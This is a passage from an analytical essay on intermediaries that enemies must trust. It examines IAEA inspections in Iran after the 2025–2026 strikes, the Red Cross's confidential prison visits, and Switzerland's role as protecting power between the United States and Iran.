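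Iran made other cuts to inspectors' access after Western governments complained at the Board. It removed surveillance cameras in 2022, and in September 2023 it barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors working there, using its right to refuse inspectors. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, called this disproportionate and unprecedented. So Iran was already using access to bargain before its nuclear plants were bombed.

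### The report, the resolution and the airstrikes

At the Board's request, Grossi produced a comprehensive report on Iran on 31 May 2025. It concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three places, including Turquzabad, in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it found no credible indication that such a programme was still running. It also said that Iran had obtained and analysed some of the agency's confidential documents. The main current concern in the report was Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons.

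On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had drafted the resolution. Israel attacked Iran early the next morning. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at nuclear sites in Isfahan.

A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Esmail Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that this came too late. He accused Grossi of obscuring the lack of proof in a biased report and making the agency a partner in the aggression. Iranian officials also said that captured Israeli files proved Grossi had coordinated with Israel, and that the agency had passed on the names of scientists who were later killed.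 One hardline newspaper called for Grossi's execution.

Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, and the inspectors left two days later. The law required Iran's top security council to approve any future visits. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in September on how inspections might resume, but UN sanctions returned that month at the European governments' request. Iran cancelled the arrangement in November 2025, after the Board passed another resolution criticising Iran.

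The airstrikes also stopped an inspection. In June 2025 Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

### Inspections during the war of 2026

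On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), a Reuters story, reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, so the damage in 2026 was presumably smaller.

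In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the move largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. The same month, Iran dismissed normal inspections during a war as "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

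Iran did allow one inspection that month, at the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September. The station runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 per cent and has not been damaged. It is the only Iranian plant inspectors have inspected since June 2025.

The agency most wants to find the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it estimates Iran had when the first attacks began. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, since the agency counts about 42 kilograms for each. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it for a year and a half. In a report to member states on 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested that Iran begin with "technical and gradual measures".

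Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that Iran was pursuing a "stonewalling strategy" and that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. Iran asked in reply whether the demand for immediate inspections was "anything other than an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack". It added that if these governments had valued safeguards, they would not have attacked facilities already under them.

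EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports a more specific Iranian concern, that whatever inspectors learned could reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it plan attacks. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026) reports that in a letter of 10 November, Araghchi asked the United Nations and the agency to condemn the offer, warning that it could endanger nuclear workers and undermine safeguards. A reward that large could tempt anyone with the right information, including an agency employee bound by confidentiality rules.

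The Western governments had a point when they said there was no technical obstacle, but so did Iran, whose objection was mainly about security. To account for the uranium, inspectors would have to establish where it is, and an air force planning to destroy it would want the same information. That information could be dangerous even if no inspector did anything wrong.

But Iran had been reducing access since 2021, so the bombing cannot explain all of its behaviour. Iran also has a reason to keep the fate of the uranium uncertain, because it can then bargain over the material and an attacker cannot be sure of destroying it. Iran told the agency that it remained committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed, but Iran would largely decide when they did.

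### Which accusations have evidence behind them

The most damaging accusation is that the agency gave Israel secrets, including scientists' names. Iranian media have published papers they say came from Israeli files, but no outside body has confirmed that these show the agency passing on secrets. The UN commission in Iraq was different, because American officials themselves confirmed much of the eavesdropping there. Several of the scientists were also publicly known. The Security Council named Fakhrizadeh in a 2007 sanctions resolution, so a killer would not have needed a leak from the agency to identify him.

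There is better evidence that the agency cannot keep its reports confidential. The Associated Press reporter Liechtenstein quoted the confidential report of 13 November the day member states received it. The source could have been any of those governments, and such reports contain much less than an inspector's notebook. Still, Iran has good reason to doubt that an assurance of secrecy from Grossi binds everyone who receives his reports.

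A leaked cable also supports the complaint that Amano favored the United States. In 2009 American diplomats in Vienna reported that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including Iran, and WikiLeaks published the cable the next year. The cable is an embassy's account of a newly elected official who was trying to please an important member, so he may have meant less than he said. It shows that his attitude was partial, or at least that he was willing to say it was, but it does not show that his findings were false. Under Amano, the agency also reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 deal, a finding the Trump administration did not want.

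The accusation that Grossi helped start the war rests mostly on how others used his report. The Board had asked for the report, much of it concerned events more than twenty years old, and it included the finding that he repeated to CNN. Netanyahu has said that he gave the order in November 2024 to prepare for the attack, more than six months before the Board's vote. The resolution made the attack easier to defend in public but did not cause it.

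Given how close war was, Iran could fairly ask why Grossi did not give more prominence to the absence of a current weapons programme. But if he had played down his other findings for that reason, he would have let the likely reaction of Israel and the United States shape what he reported. His hope of becoming UN Secretary-General also made his motives easier to question, although the post requires the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so he needed Russia and China as much as the United States.

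Iran's strongest evidence of unequal treatment is how governments responded to the strikes. The agency's Board condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor within a week. In 2025 Grossi said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but the Board did not condemn the United States or Israel. That September, Iran withdrew a draft resolution against such attacks from the agency's General Conference after the United States lobbied against it. On 30 November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was still asking for a condemnation while refusing inspections. Grossi's inspectors cannot issue one on the Board's behalf, and the United States has a seat on the Board.

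## The Red Cross and its promise of confidentiality

The nuclear agency has to report to a board of governments, some of which may be at war with the state it inspects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids that problem by reporting on a prison only to the authorities that run it. In exchange, it asks to see every prisoner and talk to each one alone. The offer appeals to governments with something to hide, which gets delegates into bad prisons but also makes critics distrust the arrangement.

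The ICRC is a private association in Geneva, founded in 1863. Its delegates first visited prisoner-of-war camps in the winter of 1914. According to *Crisis of confidence*, they sent the warring governments details as small as the soap ration and the width of the bunks. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 gave delegates a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians in wars between states. In civil wars the ICRC can only offer its services. Even where it has a right to visit, it cannot force its way in, so in practice it always needs the consent of whoever is holding the prisoners.

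### What delegates ask for

The ICRC has five conditions that it will not negotiate. Each of them blocks a fairly obvious way of deceiving a visitor.

| Delegates must be able to | Otherwise the authorities could |
|---|---|
| See all the detainees, in every place of detention | Move the worst-treated prisoners somewhere else before the visit |
| See every part of the premises that detainees use | Show the kitchen and keep the punishment cells shut |
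| Talk in private with detainees they choose themselves | Listen in, or supply prisoners who will praise the prison |
| Come back as often as necessary | Clean up for a day, or punish those who talked |
| Get a full list of detainees, or compile one | Make a prisoner disappear and deny ever having held him |

In June 1995 the ICRC closed its office in Burma (now Myanmar) because the military government ignored these procedures when it replied to the ICRC's request for visits. The ICRC Casebook's *Withdrawal of the ICRC from Burma in 1995* reproduces a news report of the decision. Delegates began visiting prisons there in 1999, after the government accepted the conditions.

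A visiting team often includes a doctor or an engineer. It meets the prison's managers, tours the buildings, interviews prisoners and then tells the managers what it found. Delegates repeat what a prisoner told them only if the prisoner agrees. Confidentiality therefore also protects prisoners, who would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet about the guards.

The authorities also have to keep the reports secret, because a government could otherwise publish a passage about new showers and leave out one about beatings. If a government does release a misleading part, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report. Confidentiality makes it harder for either side to turn a complaint into propaganda, as did the privacy rule of the US–Soviet commission.

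### The interpreter who wanted to testify

The ICRC's promise of confidentiality is worth little if a court can make its delegates testify. In 1999 the question came before the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A former ICRC interpreter had offered to testify against men accused of crimes in Bosanski Šamac, a town in northern Bosnia. He had gone with delegates to detention sites and a prisoner exchange, and prosecutors thought his evidence would help prove some of the accused guilty.

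The ICRC objected, although nobody was forcing the interpreter to testify. Prosecutors asked the judges to weigh the possible harm in each case, and suggested seven ways to conceal that an ICRC employee had testified. The ICRC answered that the evidence would reveal its source, and that commanders would shut delegates out if they even suspected the ICRC of helping prosecutors. Supporting the ICRC's position, the British general Rupert Smith described how it had arranged with the Bosnian Serbs to evacuate civilians from the enclave of Žepa in 1995. Smith thought these civilians would most likely have died without the ICRC.

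The judges ruled for the ICRC that July. The ICTY (1999) held that the 188 states that had joined the Geneva Conventions had accepted confidentiality as necessary to the ICRC's work, so the judges refused to weigh it against the value of the evidence. Judge David Hunt agreed with the result, but IWPR reported that he wanted to leave open the possibility of ICRC staff testifying.

The ruling rested on an untested prediction that the ICRC would lose access if its staff testified. The ICRC itself conceded that this fear was "incapable of complete verification", because its staff did not give evidence in court. The last exception was at Nuremberg in 1946, when three delegates answered written questions from the defence. The judges had to rely on the opinions of people who knew the work, including nine prominent figures who wrote letters in support. These opinions were plausible, but most came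 from people who already admired the ICRC. Losing the interpreter's testimony may have done little harm in this case, since the tribunal still convicted three of the accused in 2003.

The International Criminal Court later wrote the protection into Rule 73 of its procedures. The ICRC (2016) notes that no other organisation has this privilege. If judges think the ICRC's information is very important to a case, they must consult the ICRC, but they cannot order it to hand anything over. They can use its public statements, or the same facts from someone who learned them independently. By April 2015, 103 countries had also granted the ICRC legal immunities.

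### When the ICRC speaks in public

The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) makes confidentiality conditional on the authorities' willingness to act on recommendations. If private talks fail, the ICRC may quietly ask a government with influence to help. It may then say publicly that the talks are going badly, without giving details, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval.

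The Red Cross condemns specific violations in public only as a last resort, and only when four conditions are met. The violations must be serious, and either repeated or likely to be repeated. Delegates must have seen them, or have reliable evidence that others can check. Private efforts must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the people affected.

The Irish Times' *Red Cross committee denounces abuses in Myanmar* lists only five earlier public denunciations by the ICRC since 1979, including those over the Iran–Iraq war in 1987 and Rwanda in 1994. The sixth came on 29 June 2007, when ICRC's *Myanmar* (2007) accused Myanmar's government of forcing thousands of detainees a year to carry supplies for the army. It also said that soldiers had killed some of these detainees and that the army had destroyed villagers' food along the Thai border. The evidence came from what delegates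 had seen and from private interviews with thousands of people, mainly between 2000 and 2005.

Myanmar had stopped proper prison visits in late 2005, so the ICRC had already lost most of what it risked by going public. In an interview later in 2007, the ICRC's regional head said the remaining work was mostly helping amputees and paying for families to visit prisoners (ReliefWeb, *Myanmar*). Delegates got back into the prisons only in January 2013, two years after the junta handed power to an elected government (Associated Press, *Red Cross to resume visits to Myanmar detainees*, 2013). They visited 17 prisons and labour camps that year.

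The statement did not permanently end the ICRC's access, but there is little sign that it improved anything. It is also a poor test of what happens when delegates speak publicly while they still have access, because the ICRC waited until they had almost none.

### The appeal it did not make

Senior ICRC officials knew of the genocide of the Jews by the summer of 1942. They responded by drafting a public appeal that summer about the conduct of the war, according to Bugnion's *Dialogue with the past*. The appeal covered the bombing of cities, the blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners of war whom the existing convention did not protect. Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* says that 21 of the committee's 23 members supported the appeal at first.

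On 14 October 1942 the committee decided against the appeal. Even its strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. Others feared for the work the ICRC could still do for prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss government. Philipp Etter, who sat in that government and on the committee, spoke against the appeal and helped to defeat it.

During the war, 179 Red Cross delegates visited prisoner-of-war camps in 41 countries. But Germany allowed visits to its camps largely because its enemies held German soldiers under the same convention. The Soviet Union had not joined that convention, and about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, where delegates could not visit them. Concentration camp prisoners had no government holding Germans on their behalf, so the Red Cross's silence to keep its access was of little use to them.

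Bugnion, a former ICRC director, thinks the timidity of the private protests was a worse failing than the lack of a public appeal. Delegates in Berlin wrote to the German Red Cross, which the Nazis controlled, and the ICRC's leaders did not press German leaders directly until 1944. In countries allied to Germany, delegates had more freedom to act, and some, such as Friedrich Born in Hungary, saved some people from deportation. A determined private campaign there might have saved more, and would not have broken any promise of confidentiality.

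The ICRC's governing Assembly accepted much of this criticism in *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (ICRC, 2006). It admitted that the ICRC "did not do everything in its power" and had stuck to its usual procedures. In *Remembering the Shoah* (2015), Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said his predecessors had treated Nazi Germany as a normal state that sometimes broke the rules. Confidential advice can help a government like that, but it is useless when the crimes are the government's policy.

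Visits could also do harm. In June 1944 the SS showed the delegate Maurice Rossel around Theresienstadt, a ghetto it had cleaned up for the visit. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, notes the later charge that Nazi propagandists used Rossel's report to give a false picture of the camps. The modern conditions are meant to prevent such staged visits.

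### Two leaked reports on American prisons

The Wall Street Journal published a confidential ICRC report in May 2004, days after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib appeared on television. The report covered visits to prisons that the United States and its allies ran in Iraq during 2003. At Abu Ghraib that October, delegates had found prisoners naked in dark, empty cells, and the officer in charge of interrogation told them this was "part of the process".

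The ICRC's private complaints sometimes worked. After one in April 2003, the routine hooding of prisoners stopped in the interrogation section of a camp at Umm Qasr. At Abu Ghraib, though, guards took many of the worst photographs after ICRC delegates had complained. The photographs forced investigations and trials within months, which the private complaints had not done.

In 2009 the American journalist Mark Danner published a second ICRC report, on 14 men whom the CIA had held in secret prisons. Delegates had first met them in late 2006, after the government moved them to Guantanamo Bay. By then, some had been in custody for more than four years. The ICRC concluded that the CIA had tortured them.

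ICRC delegates, who had been visiting Guantanamo since January 2002, kept their access after both leaks. Their access widened in 2009. In January, before the second leak, President Barack Obama ordered American agencies to tell the ICRC about prisoners taken in armed conflict and to let it see them promptly. That August, the Pentagon began giving the ICRC the names of men held in secret camps in Iraq and Afghanistan.

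This is some evidence against the idea that any publicity will make a government shut delegates out of its prisons. But nobody showed that the ICRC had leaked either report, and it objected to the publication of both, so the US government could be furious with whoever had passed them on and still think the delegates had kept their word. It also had to answer to courts, Congress and the press, and expelling the Red Cross would have looked like an admission of guilt. A government without those pressures might have reacted differently.

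### Closed prisons in Russia and Israel, and the hostages in Gaza

Russia has such a government. On 23 September 2026 the ICRC confirmed that it had been unable to visit prisoners of war in Russia since 2024. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had raised the matter with senior officials in Russia on 1 and 2 July. Earlier in the war, the ICRC had visited thousands of prisoners on both sides, according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026).

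Most of the conditions that are supposed to make a state accept Red Cross visits were in place. Russia and Ukraine are each thought to hold thousands of prisoners, so Russia has its own captured soldiers to worry about, and the two countries still exchange captives. The Third Geneva Convention requires visits. By 1999 Russia had also signed an agreement with the ICRC that kept ICRC delegates from being called as witnesses. Confidentiality may help persuade an undecided government, but Russia seems to have decided against visits.

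The missing visits matter most for prisoners whom Russia has never acknowledged. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian government figure of about 1,500 such captives who now face prosecution. One soldier's wife said that whenever families found a relative, Russia moved him to another prison and they lost contact again. Registration and repeat visits are meant to prevent this. Families can still send letters through the ICRC, but only to confirmed prisoners of war. *Ukraine* (ICRC, 2026) says the ICRC hands these letters to the detaining authorities.

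In Gaza, the ICRC never got to visit any of the 251 hostages Hamas and its allies took in October 2023 while they were in captivity. Its delegates did collect hostages when Hamas released them, including the last 20 living ones in October 2025. Earlier that year, Hamas had turned some handovers into armed ceremonies, at which a Red Cross official signed papers on a stage. The ICRC complained publicly about the hostages' lack of privacy and dignity, but it kept collecting them because refusing could have delayed their release.

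Israel stopped Red Cross visits to Palestinian detainees after the attack of October 2023. Diakonia's *Opinion on ICRC Access to All Places of Detention* (2024) argues that this breaks the law and raises serious concern about ill-treatment. Soon after the last living hostages came home, the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, signed an order barring visits to people held as "unlawful combatants", saying the visits would harm security. Israel was then holding more than 9,000 Palestinians as security prisoners.

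### Does silence help the abusers?

People on opposite sides of these wars have made similar accusations against the ICRC. In *The Red Cross is failing Jews again*, Singer (2023) wrote that the ICRC had once more lost its moral compass. Ukrainians have said that it is too polite to Russia. Bernard Kouchner, who helped found Médecins Sans Frontières, had long used the ICRC's wartime silence to argue for a kind of humanitarian work in which aid workers speak out.

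Part of the charge is that governments can use the visits as cover, telling critics that the Red Cross visits their prisons while knowing that the visitors will not say what they saw. Another part is that confidentiality withholds evidence. Delegates may be the only outsiders who know about a crime, and if they stay silent, the victims lose their best witnesses and the prison staff have less to fear from a court.

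The ICRC replies that campaigners, journalists and prosecutors can accuse a government from outside, while its delegates can ask for a prisoner to see a doctor this week. If the delegates denounced the prison, he might lose both the doctor and their visits. The ICRC can also publish its concern when a government uses the organization's silence as cover.

This answer is good where delegates get in and someone acts on their reports, as at Umm Qasr. It is much weaker for Abu Ghraib, where delegates got in and the abuse continued. In Russia, Israel and Gaza, delegates had no visits to report on, so confidentiality hid little about the prisons. The ICRC could and did say publicly that it had no access there. Its critics wanted harsher language, which might have satisfied the families but probably would not have got delegates in.

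The hard cases are those where delegates still have access but nothing improves. The 2005 rules let the ICRC decide whether to speak out in these cases, and outsiders rarely know how many there are.

### Swiss members and Western money

Few people can correct the ICRC if it judges badly. Its Assembly has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss, who choose their own successors. Courts cannot demand its files. Prisoners can refuse to let delegates use what they said, but they cannot replace a delegate who fails to act on it. A detaining government has a strong sanction, because it can shut the ICRC out, but it is also the party with the most to hide.

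The case for an all-Swiss Assembly is that no warring government can put its own people on it. That is a real advantage over the nuclear agency's Board. In 1942, however, it gave one government, Switzerland's, a voice in the room. Bugnion says that the ICRC has since changed its relationship with Switzerland to protect its independence, and cabinet ministers no longer sit on the Assembly. Still, Spoljaric and her three predecessors had all worked for the Swiss government. (Whether other states trust Switzerland's own neutrality is a separate matter.)

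Donor governments provide about four-fifths of the ICRC's income, which gives them some influence. The United States has long been the largest donor, and most other large donors are European. Russia can point out that many of them also arm Ukraine. When donors cut their aid budgets, the ICRC has to cut too. In November 2025 it announced a 2026 budget of 1.8 billion Swiss francs, 17 per cent less than the year before, and the loss of about 2,900 jobs. Repeat visits need staff, so cuts on this scale could weaken its work even in countries that still let delegates in.

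Leaks provide the best public evidence that the ICRC does not treat its donors more gently. They revealed that in 2007 it told its largest donor, the United States, in writing that the CIA had tortured prisoners. If the confidentiality rules had worked as intended, nobody outside the ICRC and the US government would have known. Outsiders had to wait to learn about the 1942 decision until 1988, when the historian Jean-Claude Favez, who had full access to the archives, published his study.

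## Switzerland as protecting power between hostile states

Like the Red Cross, the Swiss government works confidentially between enemies. As a protecting power, it carries messages between states that have broken off relations and looks after one state's citizens and property in the other's territory.

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a state that closes its embassy entrust its interests to a protecting power, which must be a third state acceptable to the host government. In wartime, the Geneva Conventions also have protecting powers monitor how each side treats the other's captured soldiers and civilians. Like Red Cross delegates, their representatives may visit prisoner-of-war camps and talk to prisoners without witnesses. Warring states have rarely appointed protecting powers for this purpose since 1949, and the Red Cross has done most of the monitoring instead.

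A protecting power can act only if both states agree. In 2019 Switzerland said it would represent the United States in Venezuela, but Venezuela did not approve the arrangement, so it never took effect. In April 2024 Ecuadorian forces entered Mexico's embassy, and Mexico broke off relations. Both governments asked for Swiss help and had signed agreements by 24 June, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA)'s *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (2024).

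Switzerland first served as a protecting power in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when it represented Bavaria's and Baden's interests in France. It held 36 mandates during the First World War. Swissinfo's *What are Switzerland's good offices good for?* puts the peak at 219 mandates for 35 states in 1943–44, and counts 24 in 1973. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs counted eight in February 2026. The decline is weak evidence that trust in Switzerland has fallen, because demand depends mainly on how many states have cut ties.

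| State represented | Where | Since | What Switzerland does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Egypt | 1979 | Nothing at present, as the mandate is inactive |
| United States | Iran | 1980 | Consular work and messages |
| Russia | Georgia | 2009 | Protects an office with Russian staff |
| Georgia | Russia | 2009 | Protects an office with Georgian staff |
| Iran | Canada | 2019 | Represents Iran, but without consular services |
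| Mexico | Ecuador | 2024 | Protects an office with Mexican staff |
| Ecuador | Mexico | 2024 | Protects an office with Ecuadorian staff |
| Ecuador | Venezuela | 2024 | Protects an office with Ecuadorian staff |

### Passports, prisoners and messages in Tehran

The American mandate in Iran involves far more work than the others. Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979, Washington cut relations the following April, and Switzerland began representing American interests on 21 May 1980. Iran chose Algeria to represent it in Washington and later switched to Pakistan.

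The FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* lists the routine tasks as passport applications, changes in civil status and protection for American citizens. When Philippe Welti was ambassador, from 2004 to 2008, an 11-person section did this work. In Swissinfo's *'Good officer' looks back on Tehran role*, he said the mandate took about a third of his time. He carried messages between the governments himself, and typed any that had to be in writing. Switzerland charges the United States about 2 million Swiss francs a year, according to a 2012 report from the technical university ETH Zurich.

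When Iran arrests an American, the Swiss can ask to visit the prisoner. But Iran does not recognise dual nationality and has often refused to let Swiss diplomats see Americans who are also Iranian citizens. If a case attracts attention in the United States, the US government gets involved and the Swiss ambassador takes it up with the Iranian government. Swiss diplomats helped to arrange prisoner exchanges in December 2019 and June 2020. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs said the second took years to prepare.

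### How a message travelled in January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), a blog post based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes the exchange that followed.

The Americans sent Iran an urgent message through the Swiss, asking it not to escalate. The message arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran. The machine ran on a Swiss government network that also connected the foreign ministry in Bern and the Swiss embassy in Washington, and only the most senior officials had the key cards to use it. Early that morning the ambassador, Markus Leitner, hand-delivered the message to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Zarif angrily described Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of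 state, as "a bully". Two days later he phoned Leitner with a calmer reply.

On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, injuring many but killing none. It then told the United States through the Swiss that this was its revenge for Soleimani's killing and that it would stop there. The Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, citing the New York Times, says the Swiss relayed the message within two minutes and President Trump received it within five. He responded with more sanctions but did not strike back.

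Welti had set three conditions for such a channel. It had to work at any hour, stay completely confidential and carry messages without the messenger adding anything. This exchange clearly met the first condition and, as far as anyone knows, the third. The messages stayed confidential for only a week, because American and Swiss officials described them to the newspaper. The leak probably did little harm because the story made both governments look sensible.

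A senior American official told reporters that the Swiss had "played a critical role to convey messages and avoid miscalculation", according to The Washington Times (2020). The channel's effect is hard to judge, because Iran had also warned the Iraqi government before it fired, Zarif announced publicly the same night that Iran had finished its response, and neither side seems to have wanted a war. But with the Swiss passing messages, neither government had to guess the other's intentions from its speeches, which were much more threatening.

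Using a third country's network also spares two enemies from having to share a cipher to encrypt messages to each other. But in February 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. This gave them easier access to the secret messages of more than 100 countries. Iran was a customer, and in 1992 it jailed one of the firm's salesmen as a suspected spy. It kept using the Swiss channel, perhaps because it was sending those messages to Washington anyway.

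Swiss discretion can leave later disputes unsettled. In April 2024 Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel and claimed it had given the United States 72 hours' notice. Washington said it had heard only through Switzerland, when the attack was already under way. The Swiss presumably knew when they passed on the message, but Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions* reports that the ministry refused to comment.

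### Tim Guldimann's fax

In May 2003, a few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq, Welti's predecessor in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed the State Department a one-page "Roadmap" for talks with Iran. It offered full transparency about Iran's nuclear programme, action against al-Qaeda and an end to material support for Palestinian militants. In return, Iran wanted security guarantees, an end to sanctions and a promise that the United States would never push for regime change. PBS Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* notes that the offer arrived on plain paper.

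Guldimann wrote in his cover letter that Iran's supreme leader, president and foreign minister had reviewed and approved the proposal. The Washington Note, drawing on a Washington Post report, quotes him as adding that he "got the clear impression" that the regime had a strong will to tackle its problem with the United States.

The Americans did not take up the offer. The State Department thought Iran's reformist government was too weak to deliver what it promised, and the White House, having just won in Iraq, saw no need to negotiate. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (2006) cites a Financial Times story in which an official said Washington had rebuked the Swiss foreign ministry for "overstepping its diplomatic mandate".

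People still disagree about who wrote the text. According to Middle East Forum's *About that 2003 Iran 'Grand Bargain'*, Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, concluded that it was perhaps more Guldimann's work than Tehran's. The forum campaigns against Iran's government, but Armitage had favoured talking to Iran, so he had no obvious reason to dismiss an Iranian offer. The forum also says that Zarif, then at the United Nations, denied in an email that the text came from Iran. The Nation's *Is the Bush Administration Lying About Iran?* cites two former senior officials who took the opposite view and thought the US government had missed a major opportunity.

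Iranian officials may have helped with a paper that they wanted to be able to disown. That would explain both the cover letter and Zarif's denial, but nobody has proved it. Doubts about Guldimann made the offer easier to ignore, though they probably weren't decisive, since the White House was not looking for a deal.

Welti's rule would have required Guldimann to leave out his own impression. But without that impression, officials in Washington would have had even less reason to take an unsigned sheet of paper seriously. The rule suits messages like those of January 2020, which both governments were willing to put their names to. The Americans left the mandate with Switzerland after 2003, so their suspicion of Guldimann did not extend to the Swiss channel.

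### Why both governments accept the Swiss

Hostile states are usually said to choose Switzerland as a protecting power because it is neutral. Erik Lang, the ambassador when the mandate began, also cited neutrality, but added that the Swiss had "acquired know-how in this delicate matter" (Zein, in *Why do Iran and the US choose Switzerland as common ground*).

But Switzerland has not treated the United States and Iran alike. It adopted UN sanctions against Iran in 2010 and went further in 2011 and 2012, though it did not ban trade in Iranian crude oil. Its ambassador in Tehran regularly travels to Washington to explain Iranian politics to officials, including some from the intelligence agencies. Iran has put up with this. Cyrus Schayegh, a historian in Geneva, told Swissinfo that the Iranians would keep the channel open because the Americans trusted the Swiss. On this view, Iran needs a messenger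 whom Washington will believe, even if that messenger is not equally close to both sides.

It helps that Switzerland is small, has no forces in the region and cannot threaten Iran. The Swiss also reassure both governments by saying almost nothing about the mandate, although this leaves outsiders little evidence of how well they do the job. At talks in June 2026, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) cited its long service as a particular reason for the trust it enjoyed, according to its *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026). That is plausible, but a mandate can also last for decades because neither side has a good reason to replace it.

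Welti was frank about Swiss self-interest. He told Swissinfo that countries at war tend to push outsiders aside, and that good offices kept Switzerland "in the minds of other governments" as a useful country. Many countries had resented Swiss neutrality in the Second World War, and this work let the Swiss show they were "not just profiteers". Switzerland also has trade interests, and in 2008 its foreign minister was widely criticised for attending the signing of a gas contract in Tehran.

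An intermediary's self-interest is probably a stronger basis for trust than its reputation for goodwill. This fits Russell Hardin's view that a trustworthy person wants the relationship to last. Switzerland would gain almost nothing by altering a message and could lose a role it has spent 150 years building. Iran and the United States also communicate through other countries, so they would have a fair chance of noticing an altered message.

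### Russia refuses, and China makes a deal

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That summer it agreed to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, but Russia refused. According to Swissinfo, Russia said Switzerland was no longer neutral and could not represent Ukraine in Russia or Russia in Ukraine.

Switzerland does not accept that its economic sanctions against Russia breach its neutrality. The FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026) lists the main duties of a neutral state, which include staying out of wars and giving neither side military support. The list does not mention economic sanctions. Switzerland therefore has a reasonable legal case, but Russia could still refuse to accept it as a protecting power.

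Russia has also been less consistent than its statement suggests. Switzerland still represents it in Georgia, and in February 2026 Russia sent a delegation to Geneva for talks with Ukraine and the United States. That April, JAMnews reported, Russia's foreign ministry was still considering moving the long-running Geneva talks on Georgia elsewhere because of questions about Swiss neutrality. Russia seems to reject Swiss help when Swiss sanctions concern the war in question or when it can do without that help, and to accept it when convenient.

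Iran's tolerance of Swiss sanctions supports this reading. Iran had no embassy in Washington and few other ways to reach an American president as quickly, whereas Russia still had diplomatic relations with the United States and could talk to it directly. But Switzerland's sanctions on Russia may have worried Iran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said in Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) that they had "fuelled fears" in Tehran that Switzerland might freeze Iranian money again.

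In the Gulf, Switzerland lost work for a different reason. It had represented Iran and Saudi Arabia in each other's capitals since 2018, two years after they broke off relations. In March 2023, after mediation by China, the two countries announced that they would restore ties. Oman and Iraq had also helped, but Switzerland had no part in the mediation. Both Swiss mandates ended that year.

A protecting power's work ends when the two states reconcile, so the end of Switzerland's role was not a sign of distrust. But the episode showed that carrying messages for years does not necessarily lead to a seat at the negotiations. China was a major buyer of both countries' oil and could offer them things that Switzerland could not. "China carries more weight; we should have no illusions about this," said Fabian Molina, a Social Democratic member of the Swiss parliament.

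### The 2026 war and the Swiss debate

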